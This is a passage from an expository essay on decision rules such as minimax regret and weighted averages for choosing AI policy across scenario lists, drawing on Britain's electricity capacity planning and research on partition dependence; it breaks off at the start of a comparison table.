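At the minimax-regret level, regret is the same in the lowest and highest scenarios, so e^x = (e³ − e)/2 = 8.68 and x is 2.16. Regret is then 0.47 under both Plateau and Rapid progress and 0.01 under Steady. The level is above the midpoint of 2 because underspending causes more regret than overspending by the same amount.

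For the equal-weight average, the best level satisfies e^x = (e + e² + e³)/3 = 10.06, so x is 2.31. The rules give similar levels for the original list, but changing the list affects those levels differently.

| Change to the list | Minimax regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 2.31 |
| Lowest scenario listed ten times | 2.16 | 1.52 |
| Highest scenario listed ten times | 2.16 | 2.87 |
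| Middle scenario moved from 2 to 2.9 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Highest scenario moved from 3 to 4 | 2.85 | 3.07 |
| Lowest scenario moved from 1 to 0 | 1.85 | 2.25 |

Adding copies of a scenario moves the average a long way but doesn't change the minimax regret answer, because minimax regret ignores duplicates. Even a large revision of the middle scenario has no effect on that answer. But when the highest scenario moves from 3 to 4, the minimax regret answer rises by 0.69, most of the distance the scenario moved.

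The average rises by even more in that case, 0.76, so minimax regret isn't always the more sensitive rule when an extreme scenario moves. The two rules differ much more when the lowest scenario moves. Moving it down by one unit lowers the minimax-regret answer by 0.31 and the average by only 0.06. The average barely changes because the lowest scenario contributes so little to the total cost of risk. The minimax-regret answer depends on just two scenarios, and this is one of them, so a critic who thinks its ideal level is too low has an objection that affects the budget.

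### How Britain decided how much electricity capacity to buy

British energy planners used minimax regret for a real decision of this kind. National Grid, then the electricity system operator, had a legal duty to advise the government each year on how much generating capacity to secure. Its 2015 report covered the winter of 2019–20, for an auction scheduled for December 2015, according to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015). The panel independently reviews these reports for the government.

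National Grid's list had 19 entries, made up of five main scenarios and 14 "sensitivities". A sensitivity changes a main scenario in some respect, for example by assuming a colder winter or less renewable generation. Four of the main scenarios were National Grid's own, and the fifth came from the Department of Energy and Climate Change. National Grid eventually excluded the department's scenario because National Grid's advice had to be independent of government.

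The cost of each capacity level was £49,000 a year per megawatt of capacity plus £17,000 per megawatt-hour of expected unmet demand. An extra megawatt therefore pays for itself if the system would otherwise be short for more than 2.88 hours a year (49,000/17,000). The government's reliability standard is almost the same, at 3 hours of expected shortage a year. Each additional megawatt prevents less shortage than the last, so the cost curves are convex and the theorem applies.

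Zachary reanalysed the report with National Grid's data and found that minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts (GW). Two sensitivities determined that answer. "Slow Progression Low Demand" required little capacity, and "Consumer Power Cold" required a lot. Neither was a main scenario. The other 17 entries could have changed considerably without affecting the answer, and leaving out the department's scenario made no difference.

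National Grid itself recommended 47.9 GW. It considered only 19 capacity levels, one for each entry on the list, set just high enough to meet the reliability standard in that entry. As Zachary notes, the 0.1 GW difference is negligible beside the other uncertainties. However, the 47.9 GW level came from one of the more minor sensitivities. Deleting that sensitivity would have removed the option, even though the sensitivity had no influence on where the two deciding curves crossed. The available levels were closely spaced in that range, so the recommendation would probably not have changed much.

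Zachary also asked which probabilities would have led a planner who minimises expected cost to the same 47.8 GW. If only the two deciding sensitivities can happen, they are 68 percent for low demand and 32 percent for the cold winter. Many other sets of probabilities over the 19 entries also give 47.8 GW, so the 68 and 32 percent can't be taken as National Grid's beliefs, but a critic can still assess whether they are reasonable. In the AI spending model, the equivalent probabilities are 66 percent for Plateau and 34 percent for Rapid progress.

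### Why the averages barely moved

Equal weights would have led to nearly the same purchase.

| List | Capacity under equal weights |
|---|---|
| Five main scenarios | 47.7 GW |
| Four main scenarios, without the department's | 48.0 GW |
| All 19 entries | 48.0 GW |
| 18 entries, without the department's | 48.1 GW |

The lowest and highest of these figures differ by 0.4 GW, which would cost about £20 million a year at £49,000 per megawatt. Going from five entries to 19 could have changed the weights drastically, but it moved the answer by only 0.3 GW. An analyst who saw only this case might conclude that equal weights are safe.

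Zachary gives two reasons for the stability. The regret curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in their position along the capacity axis, and the scenarios were spread fairly evenly between the extremes. The spending model shows why this combination matters. Its minimax-regret answer depends on (e³ − e)/2, which is also the average of e^a when the ideal level a is spread evenly over every value from 1 to 3. So the equal-weight answer approaches the minimax-regret answer as more evenly spaced scenarios fill the range. The equal-weight answer is 2.31 with three scenarios, 2.24 with five and 2.18 with 19, compared with 2.16 for minimax regret.

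The agreement disappears when the scenarios are unevenly spaced. Suppose the analyst starts with five scenarios whose ideal levels are evenly spaced from 1 to 3, then adds 14 more, all with an ideal level of 3. The equal-weight answer rises from 2.24 to 2.85. If all 14 have an ideal level of 1 instead, it falls to 1.50. Minimax regret gives 2.16 on both lists. National Grid could have produced a lopsided list like this by adding 14 versions of a cold winter and none of low demand.

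Lists of AI futures are unlikely to be evenly spaced, because a workshop can easily write more variants of one future than of another. The strategies' payoffs also may not change smoothly from one scenario to the next. The British result is good evidence about well-spread scenarios on a line, but it offers little reassurance about a short list of AI strategies.

### Whether Britain still uses the method

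Britain still uses minimax regret, but its reviewers want to rely on it less. Their concerns have mostly been about the extreme scenarios.

After Zachary presented his analysis to National Grid, it became the basis for a detailed study of sensitivities in the 2017 capacity report, and that year's recommendation held up. National Grid's academic advisers, Wilson and Zachary, also found that giving low probabilities to extreme outliers would hardly change the results. The Panel of Technical Experts replied in its *PTE Report 2017* (2017) that this didn't settle the matter. It still wanted to see lower weights tested on the extremes of the ranges that National Grid actually used. The panel was right to ask for this, because those extremes determine the result.

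By 2021 the extreme scenarios had become a practical problem. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the National Grid ESO Electricity Capacity Report 2021* (2021) describes the result as "essentially determined" by the most pessimistic and most optimistic cases. In the pessimistic case, power stations with contracts fail to provide the capacity they promised, while in the optimistic case more capacity is available than expected. The operator recommended 4.5 GW for the auction held one year ahead, 2.4 GW above its central forecast, and 44.1 GW for the auction held four years ahead, compared with a central forecast of 41.3 GW.

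The panel then ran something close to a leave-one-out test. The two most pessimistic sensitivities on the one-year list were similar, with 5.2 GW and 4.8 GW of missing capacity. Removing both lowered the recommendation from 4.5 to 4.1 GW. It made sense to remove both, because removing only the larger would have left its near-duplicate as the most pessimistic case.

The decision rule stayed the same, but part of the increase in the national target came from a change in how the operator built one sensitivity, the pessimistic case. The operator had combined the risks at individual plants with a root-sum-square formula, then switched to adding them, which gives a larger total. Three separate risks of 1 GW, for example, come to about 1.7 GW under the formula and 3 GW when added. The panel asked the operator to explain the switch.

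The panel also keeps in mind that the system operator has a reason to be cautious, because a blackout would damage its reputation while consumers pay for surplus capacity. Since the operator also writes the list of sensitivities, it would benefit from making an extreme case slightly too pessimistic. The panel has found no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited its position, but the incentive is a good reason to have someone else review the two scenarios that decide the result.

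In 2025 the operator, by then called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), calculated the minimax-regret result for the one-year auction and added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) supported the addition but called it a sign of the method's limitations. It also noted that the government had set the two cost constants more than ten years earlier. If those figures are out of date, the ideal level is wrong in every scenario, and choosing the scenarios more carefully will not correct it.

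NESO did the same in its latest report. According to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), NESO recommended 5.0 GW for the one-year auction, again including a premium of 0.4 GW, and 41.4 GW for the four-year auction. The energy department, DESNZ (2026), considered the panel's advice before confirming the parameters for both auctions, which it plans to hold in March 2027.

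The panel attributes the premium to a shorter list of sensitivities in the regret calculation, because NESO now represents more of the uncertainty with probability distributions around a central forecast. By Zachary's theorem, shortening the list can change the answer only if it removes one of the two extremes or makes it less extreme. This presumably happened at the pessimistic end, because NESO had to add capacity to keep reliability at the level ministers had accepted in earlier years.

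The Panel of Technical Experts would like NESO to finish the change. Under the plan they have discussed, anything that analysts can estimate statistically, such as demand, plant outages and weather, would get a probability distribution. Structural changes and special events could stay in the regret calculation or become separate stress tests. Progress has been slow, and nobody has yet worked out how to get a capacity target from the distributions. The panel thinks some of the remaining sensitivities, including the weather-related ones, could also become distributions.

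## Replacing equal weights with better ones

Equal weights worked well enough for National Grid because its scenarios were spaced fairly evenly along a single scale. AI futures aren't spaced that way, so an analyst who wants to keep averaging needs another way to set the weights.

### Weighting the branches first

In Sinn's probability tree, each fork divides the weight equally. An analyst can instead give each broad branch its own probability and then divide it among the branch's variants. Suppose Rapid progress gets 35 percent, and Plateau and Steady get 32.5 percent each. If the workshop writes four variants of Rapid progress, they share the 35 percent. If it adds a fifth, that variant's share comes out of the same 35 percent, and the probabilities of Plateau and Steady don't change.

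Duplicates within a branch then do no harm. Hedge's mean is 6.3 whether Rapid progress fills one column or fifty.

A tree also limits the effect of near-duplicates. If every variant's payoffs lie within e of the original Rapid column, an option's average over the branch changes by at most e, and its overall mean by at most 0.35e. The gap between two options can therefore change by at most 0.7e. Hedge leads Accelerate, the next-best option, by 0.45, so variants within 0.6 points of the original can't change the choice, however many there are and however the analyst divides the branch's 35 percent among them.

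But someone still has to supply the 35 percent. An analyst who gives every branch the same weight has only moved the problem from the scenarios to the branches. If the tree has two forks that each divide the weight in half, and the first separates one scenario from the other two, that scenario gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each.

| Question at the first fork | Plateau | Steady | Rapid | Highest average |
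|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does capability keep improving? | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Accelerate |
| Does the moderate pace hold? | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Accelerate and Hedge tie |
| Does AI overtake experts within a few years? | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Prepare |

All three are sensible opening questions. Each row has the same weights, and therefore the same results, as a flat list with one scenario entered twice, so a tree with equal forks is useful only if someone can defend the forks.

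It also can't correct for duplicates on different branches. If the first fork has four branches, and two of them are rapid progress through larger training runs and rapid progress through better algorithms, equal weights again give Rapid half the total.

### Discounting scenarios that resemble each other

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they average the forecasts of many models, since some of the models share code. If three models are versions of one program, a simple average counts that program three times. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, note that people often call the simple average "model democracy".

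Similarity weights reduce the vote of any entry that has close relatives. In one common form, the raw weight of scenario i is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(d(i, j)/σ)²)),

where the sum runs over every other scenario j, d(i, j) is the distance between the two scenarios, and σ is a distance scale that the analyst chooses. The analyst then divides each raw weight by the total so that the weights sum to one.

An exact duplicate is at distance zero, and exp(0) is 1. If nothing else on the list is close, two duplicates each have a raw weight of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Together they count as one scenario. Ten copies get a tenth each. This corrects the average even if nobody notices the duplicates or draws a tree.

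Scenarios that are similar but not identical are harder to handle, because the result depends on σ. If the distance between two scenarios is the largest difference in any option's payoff, Plateau and Steady are 3 points apart, Steady and Rapid are 8 apart, and Plateau and Rapid are 10 apart.

| Distance scale σ | Weight on Rapid | Accelerate | Hedge | Prepare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.67 | Hedge |
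| 3 | 41 percent | 5.35 | 6.19 | 6.14 | Hedge |
| 5 | 44 percent | 5.02 | 6.11 | 6.37 | Prepare |
| 10 | 38 percent | 5.57 | 6.23 | 5.96 | Hedge |

When σ is small, the formula treats the three scenarios as unrelated and gives them equal weights. When σ is very large, it treats all three as similar, and the weights are again nearly equal. At intermediate values, it treats Plateau and Steady as similar to each other and Rapid as different, which gives Rapid more weight and can make Prepare the choice. The payoff table doesn't show which σ is right, so an analyst should at least report the results for several values.

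If we measure distance by payoffs, the recession that lowered every payoff in Plateau by eight points would also change the weights, even though it favours no AI strategy, because it would move Plateau from 3 to 11 points away from Steady. Measuring distance by regrets avoids this. But with either measure, adding an option to the menu can move two close scenarios apart, so the similarity-weighted average lacks the menu independence of an ordinary average.

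The formula also gives a full share of the weight to any far-fetched scenario whose payoffs resemble nothing else on the list. When two climate models produce similar outputs, it can be a sign that the teams built on the same code, which is a reason to discount them. But two AI scenarios can have similar payoffs for unrelated reasons, and then there is no obvious reason why they should split a single share.

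### Asking people for probabilities

Experts could simply state how likely each scenario is. Unfortunately, their answers depend on the list too.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw all seven, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three branches missing. The cars from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse. Splitting a branch in two also made its contents seem more important.

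Both findings matter for AI scenarios. If a workshop leaves out a scenario of rapid progress, experts who weight the list will probably not put the full probability of the missing scenario under "other". If the workshop splits rapid progress into two scenarios, experts will probably give the two more total probability than they would have given a single one.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced a similar effect by changing only the wording of a question. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, so someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from 1/2. The second suggests seven possibilities, one for each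 day, and a starting point of 1/7. Psychologists call this effect *partition dependence*.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tabulate the original results.

| Question | People | Measure | Two-way wording | Many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three events about which people knew little | 94 | Share answering one divided by the number of possibilities | 19 percent | 49 percent |
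| Will the week's warmest day be a weekday? | 42 | Mean probability | 61 percent | 72 percent |
| Will a job applicant get an offer? | 73 | Median probability | 40 percent | 23 percent |
| Take $10, or bet on one stock rising most of 30? | 144 | Share choosing the bet | 23 percent | 11 percent |

The many-way wording raised people's answers to the weekday question, where the many-way starting point is 5/7 because five of the seven days are weekdays. This rules out the explanation that the wording just makes people give low numbers. The wording also affected answers to the job question, even though people knew that the company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants and had read part of a recommendation letter.

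Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same bias when analysts list exclusive events and ask for the probability of each, which is the usual way to weight a scenario table. The answers lean towards giving each listed event the same probability. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal probabilities and don't adjust them enough.

The original studies used small samples, and the effect is probably weaker than they suggest. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They found the effect for the temperature, weekday and job questions, and for a question about a women's lacrosse league, but no consistent support for it in the stock question or the bet. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications,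 lists it as mixed. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts one effect consistent with the original, seven in the same direction but smaller, and two indistinguishable from zero.

It is some comfort that the bet failed to replicate, because it was the only study in which people made a choice. But an analyst who uses experts' stated probabilities in an average doesn't need the experts to choose anything, so a shift of a few points in their answers can be enough to affect the result.

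Suppose an expert's considered view gives Rapid progress 20 percent and Plateau and Steady 40 percent each, and suppose that stated answers are 70 percent considered view and 30 percent equal shares. On the original list, the expert gives Rapid 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 33.3, or 24 percent, and Accelerate has the highest average. If the list divides Rapid in two, equal shares give the two parts 50 percent together, so the expert's answers for them add up to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50, or 29 percent. Hedge now narrowly has the highest average, although the expert's considered view hasn't changed. The 30 percent weight on equal shares is an assumption, and a smaller weight would distort the answers less.

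### Correcting the answers

An analyst can measure this pull by giving different lists to randomly chosen halves of a panel. In the example, the halves would answer 24 and 29 percent for Rapid. Their answers differ by 5 points and the equal shares differ by 16.7 points, so the pull is 5/16.7, or 30 percent. Removing it from the 24 percent answer gives (24 − 10)/0.7, the expert's original 20 percent.

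This needs more experts than most panels have. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points and each half contains 20 people, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a real 5-point shift would be hard to tell from noise.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, propose a correction that works on one person's answers. Their model also treats a stated probability as a mixture of underlying support and equal shares, so the pull toward equal shares cancels when the analyst subtracts one answer from another given for the same number of possibilities.

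For the AI table, the analyst would ask for probabilities on two yes-or-no questions: whether progress will be no faster than in Plateau, and whether it will be no faster than in Steady. The expert above answers 0.7 × 40 + 15 = 43 percent to the first and 0.7 × 80 + 15 = 71 percent to the second. The difference is 28 points, which is 0.7 times the 40 percent that the expert really gives to Steady. If there were several scenarios in the middle of the scale, the differences for them would have the right proportions.

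Plateau and Rapid are at the ends of the scale, though, so neither has a second answer to subtract. The analyst would have to estimate the pull separately for these two, and Rapid is the scenario the government cares most about. Clemen and Ulu describe their evidence that the method works as preliminary.

In long questionnaires, people also anchor on their answers to earlier questions. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model this effect in surveys completed online or in workbooks. An expert asked about three differently divided lists may therefore give consistent numbers because of anchoring, which would make the numbers seem more reliable than they are.

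Asking people for a probability range instead of one number doesn't reliably help. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the possibilities were divided, although a range could in principle express ignorance without favouring any division.

### Asking a language model instead

Recent tests suggest that whether a language model would be more consistent depends heavily on the model and the question.

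*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two models on items where exactly one of three labels applied, asking separately about each label. Coherent probabilities would add up to 1. Jev, a specialised decision model, gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, gave probabilities that added up to 0.71 on average and fell below 1 on 132 items. Both models also gave "A or B" a lower probability than the sum of their separate probabilities for A and B, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. So either model would tend to give rapid progress more total weight if the analyst asked about its two variants separately.

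Stronger models do better when a problem comes with all its numbers, but nearly all questions about AI futures are qualitative. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked seven frontier models against the law of total probability, which requires an event's overall probability to equal the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case. In all three groups of questions that came in both a fully specified and a qualitative version, every model's average error was larger on the qualitative version. In the hardest group, these averages ranged from 0.012 to 0.376 in log-odds on the fully specified questions and from 0.164 to 0.798 on the qualitative ones. An error of 0.798 would turn a 50 percent probability into 69 percent.

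The closest test to regrouping a scenario list comes from research on vision models. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) merged some of the answer options in questions about images and measured how inconsistent the models' probabilities became. For the smallest base model, the average inconsistency on a 100-point scale was about 16 to 17 when its top probability was below 90 percent, and 9.3 otherwise. A training method called CORE cut the first figure to between 5 and 8 and the second to 1.9, while ordinary fine-tuning made both worse. This is encouraging evidence that training can reduce the inconsistency, but it comes from image questions with known answers, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

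Anyone who uses a language model to weight scenarios can easily run the same test by asking for weights on several versions of the list and adding up the weights of each split scenario's parts.

### Asking whether the probability crosses a line

The analyst may not need a precise probability. If Plateau and Steady are equally likely and Rapid progress has probability r, the mean payoffs are

- Accelerate: 9 − 9r
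- Hedge: 7 − 2r
- Prepare: 3.5 + 6.5r

Hedge beats Accelerate when r is above 2/7 and beats Prepare when r is below 7/17, so it has the highest average when Rapid's probability is between about 29 and 41 percent. A reader can judge whether the probability lies between these *break-even weights* without accepting any single number. Someone who thinks it is about 30 to 40 percent can support Hedge, while someone who would never go above 20 percent should prefer Accelerate.

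Break-even weights apply to the total probability of rapid progress, so they don't depend on how many columns rapid progress is split into. They also reduce the harm from partition dependence. If it shifts someone's estimate by five points, that matters when their view is close to 29 or 41 percent, but not when it is 10 or 70 percent.

The width of the range shows how fragile a recommendation is. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It knows that either one cupcake has broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten have.

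| Payoff | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

With equal weights, checking has the highest mean by one unit, but it keeps that lead only while the probability of one broken cupcake is between 49.99 and 50.01 percent. An analyst who reported only that equal weights favour checking would conceal that a tiny change in that probability overturns the result. Hedge's range of 12 percentage points is much more useful.

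That range still depends on an assumption about the other two scenarios.

| Plateau's share of the probability outside Rapid | Hedge has the highest average when Rapid is between |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 17 and 29 percent |
| 25 percent | 23 and 35 percent |
| 50 percent | 29 and 41 percent |
| 75 percent | 33 and 46 percent |
| 100 percent | 37.5 and 50 percent |

The first and last ranges don't overlap, so two people who both put Rapid at 32 percent could disagree about the strategy because, if Rapid doesn't happen, one expects a plateau and the other steady progress. An analyst should publish the whole table, or the two inequalities behind it, not just the middle row.

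The range also depends on the payoffs. If Accelerate scored −5 under Rapid progress instead of 0, Hedge would overtake it at a probability of 17 percent instead of 29, with Plateau and Steady equally likely. Being slightly outside the range makes little difference. At 45 percent, Prepare's mean is only about a third of a point above Hedge's, which a planner who prefers Hedge for other reasons could reasonably accept. At 60 percent, the gap grows to 1.6 points.

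### Putting weights into minimax regret

The other possibility is to give minimax regret some of the information it lacks. Halpern and Leung start with several probability distributions over the possible futures and give each one a weight between 0 and 1. For each option, the planner calculates the expected regret under every distribution, multiplies it by that distribution's weight, and takes the largest result. The planner then picks the option whose largest result is smallest. The weights needn't sum to 1, but at least one must equal 1.

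This rule is ordinary minimax regret if every weight is 1 and each distribution puts all its probability on a different scenario, and it maximizes expected payoff if there is only one distribution. The weights let the planner move between the two as evidence comes in. After an observation, the planner multiplies each weight by the probability that its distribution assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

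Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weights become 1 and about 0.39. Checking had the smallest maximum regret before the news, at 4,999, but now continuing does, at about 3,900. Under ordinary minimax regret, the robot would still check.

The same updating works on the AI table. Suppose next year's results had a probability of 10 percent under Plateau, 30 percent under Steady and 60 percent under Rapid progress. The weights become 1/6, 1/2 and 1. The largest weighted regrets are 10 for Accelerate, 5 for Hedge and 1.5 for Prepare, so the choice moves from Hedge to Prepare. A government can therefore learn from what happens even if it starts without probabilities for the scenarios.

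Exact copies don't affect this rule if each keeps the full weight of the original, because multiplying the same regret by the same weight gives a number already on the list. Halpern and Leung's updating rule is consistent with this. When two distributions become identical after an observation, the rule merges them and keeps the larger weight instead of adding the two.

An analyst used to probabilities might instead split one weight among the copies, as in a probability tree. Neither Halpern and Leung nor Dominitz and Manski work through that case. Suppose Plateau and Steady each have weight 1, and the copies of Rapid progress share a weight of 1.

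| Copies of Rapid | Accelerate | Hedge | Prepare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | Hedge |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Hedge |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3 | 8 | Hedge |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 | Accelerate |

With four copies, each has a weight of a quarter, and Accelerate's weighted regret in each falls from 10 to 2.5. Taking the maximum doesn't add these four values back together, so listing a danger more often makes it count for less, whereas under an equal-weight average it would count for more. Copies must therefore share the original scenario's weight if the rule adds across scenarios, but each must keep the full weight if the rule takes a maximum. Using probabilities from a finely divided tree to weight maximum regret would be a serious mistake.

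### Partial members of the list

Dominitz and Manski instead use weights to express how far a scenario belongs on the list at all. Each scenario gets a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, because they think ordinary decision theory is too rigid in treating a scenario as either on the list or off it. Their version of minimax regret multiplies each regret by the scenario's degree of membership before taking the maximum. It matches the ordinary rule when every listed scenario has the same degree.

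Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to sum to one. A planner can therefore change one scenario's degree without changing the others, and adding a scenario doesn't automatically reduce the degrees of those already listed. A workshop might still divide a fixed total among the scenarios out of habit, with the bad results just described.

Weighting regrets by membership helps when people dispute whether a scenario belongs on the list, as they might with dangerous rapid progress. Suppose the analyst splits Rapid into dangerous and benign variants, and gives the dangerous one a membership of m and every other scenario a membership of 1. The largest weighted regrets are then 22m for Accelerate, the larger of 3 and 9m for Hedge, and 8 for Prepare. Accelerate has the smallest of these if m is below about 0.14, Hedge does from there up to about 0.89, and Prepare does above that.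 People who disagree about whether the dangerous scenario is credible would therefore still choose Hedge unless their views were quite extreme.

Nobody knows what a membership of 0.5 means in practice. Dominitz and Manski say it isn't a probability, and they chose the term "membership" because it doesn't suggest a particular interpretation. They plan to find out whether decision makers can state such numbers and find them useful. Until someone has done that, thresholds like 0.14 and 0.89 are easier to defend than a single value.

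The choice of rule matters here too. Dominitz and Manski also consider adding up payoffs weighted by membership, which for a finite list gives the same ranking as expected payoff. If every scenario has a membership of 1 and the analyst lists Rapid progress twice, this sum favours Prepare, as the equal-weight average does. Under maximin, when all payoffs are positive, a scenario with zero membership shouldn't count at all, but it makes every option's worst weighted payoff zero, so all the options tie.

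They also allow for a future that isn't on the list. The planner gives "none of the above" a degree of membership and sets a limit on how far each option could fall short of the best option in that future. Suppose its membership is 0.5 and the limits are 20 points for Accelerate, 12 for Hedge and 6 for Prepare. The weighted regrets are then 10, 6 and 3. None of these exceeds the option's maximum regret on the original table (10, 6 and 8), so Hedge still wins. If the limit for Hedge were more than 16 points, Prepare would win instead.

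Dominitz and Manski connect this to the precautionary principle, which favours safe options over those exposed to unpleasant surprises. They apply the criticism to Manski's earlier work, which used minimax regret to compare climate policies across six climate models. They write that this analysis was too optimistic if warming may exceed every model's forecast. The limits are guesses about something nobody has described, so they are at least as open to dispute as any weight. But even experienced mechanics made only about half the allowance they should have for the missing branches of the fault tree, and a planner who has to fill in a "none of the above" column is at least less likely to forget that possibility.

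## Checking a published AI strategy analysis

An analyst who borrows a published list of AI scenarios also adopts the list's way of dividing the future. Four well-known lists divide it differently, so giving every scenario equal weight implies something different about AI on each list.

### What the published lists divide by

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress from 2025 stalls, slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates. Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities run ahead of the others or lag behind. One variant is a "forgetful" AI that reasons well but can't retain anything new it learns on the job. The experts they consulted expected something like the two middle scenarios, but thought a much wider range was plausible.

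*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds the question of who controls AI. Its five scenarios differ in whether automated AI research makes capability grow quickly or gradually, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems. They are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings.

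Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, divide AI scenarios by how governments respond. Their four scenarios are an international halt to frontier AI development, a US National Project that races for control of AI, a Light-Touch world much like today's, and a Threat of Sabotage that slows everyone down. They consider all but the halt unacceptably dangerous. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates such a halt.

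The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight outcomes of AGI for world politics. The summary reprinted by geopolitic.ro (2025) gives three examples. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

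Some of these scenarios are also strategies that a government could choose. The National Project belongs in a row of the table for the US government, which could choose it, but in a column for the Dutch government, for which it is something that may happen. An analyst therefore has to decide whose choice the table represents before scoring anything. The OECD paths need similar care, because Hobbs and colleagues note that policy could stall or speed up progress. If Accelerate makes rapid progress more likely, the column a government ends up in depends partly on the row it picks, and neither minimax regret nor an equal-weight average allows for that.

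Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their paths and say that the four don't cover every plausible future. CFG considered assigning likelihoods and decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. Even so, one of its main takeaways is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Barnett and Scher rate each of their scenarios low, middling or high on four kinds of risk. None of the three works averages strategies' payoffs across its scenarios or calculates regret.

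### The weights that equal counting implies

Only the OECD and CFG lists divide scenarios mainly by the pace of AI progress. The table shows how much weight an equal-weight average would put on progress slower than today's. The publishers don't average their scenarios, so these weights don't represent their beliefs.

| List | Entries that count as slower | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, four paths | Stalls and Slows | 50 percent |
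| OECD, eight variants | The four variants of those paths | 50 percent |
| CFG, five scenarios | Plateau | 20 percent |
| CFG, five scenarios | Plateau and Big AI | 40 percent |

Big AI is a borderline case because capable agents transform whole industries but AI research speeds up only moderately. Counting CFG's ten endings instead of its five scenarios gives the same shares, because each scenario has two endings. But one of Plateau's endings starts with a breakthrough that makes AI agents reliable over longer periods, before cyberattacks and slower development limit progress. An analyst who didn't count that ending as slow would get 10 or 30 percent.

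*AI Scenarios 2030*, on the British government's website, groups five scenarios under three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. If each trajectory gets equal weight, slower progress gets a third of the total. It can't get exactly a third if each scenario gets equal weight, because five scenarios don't divide evenly among three trajectories. Anyone who averages therefore has to choose whether to weight the trajectories or the scenarios equally.

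The shares can change again when another paper borrows the scenarios. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites the OECD's four paths and repeats its view that the evidence can't rule any of them out. It then asks governments to prepare for at least three conditions: progress slows, continues or accelerates. The words "at least" leave room for a stall, but a planner who used only the three named conditions and weighted them equally would give slower progress a third of the weight instead of half.

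CFG's method shows how a share can emerge without anyone choosing it. CFG explains that its list began as nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines, partly to avoid overwhelming readers.

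Automated AI research is present in 256 of the 512 combinations. CFG ruled out a US-China arms race without automated research as unrealistic, which removes 128 combinations. It also treated misalignment as a lesser concern without automated research, and dropping the combinations that have neither automated research nor a solution to alignment removes another 64. That leaves 256 combinations with automated research and 64 without, so equal weights would put only 20 percent on futures without it. CFG had sensible reasons for each exclusion, but that 20 percent isn't a forecast. The other exclusions CFG describes don't involve these questions, so they would shrink both groups in the same proportion and leave the 20 percent unchanged.

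These shares can change which AI strategy has the highest average. Suppose the analyst counts the OECD's stalled path as Plateau, its slowed and continued paths as Steady, and its accelerated path as Rapid progress. Suppose the analyst also counts CFG's Big AI scenario as Steady, and its Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff (in which AI research speeds itself up) scenarios as Rapid progress.

| List | Weight on Plateau, Steady, Rapid | Equal-weight choice | Minimax-regret choice |
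|---|---|---|---|
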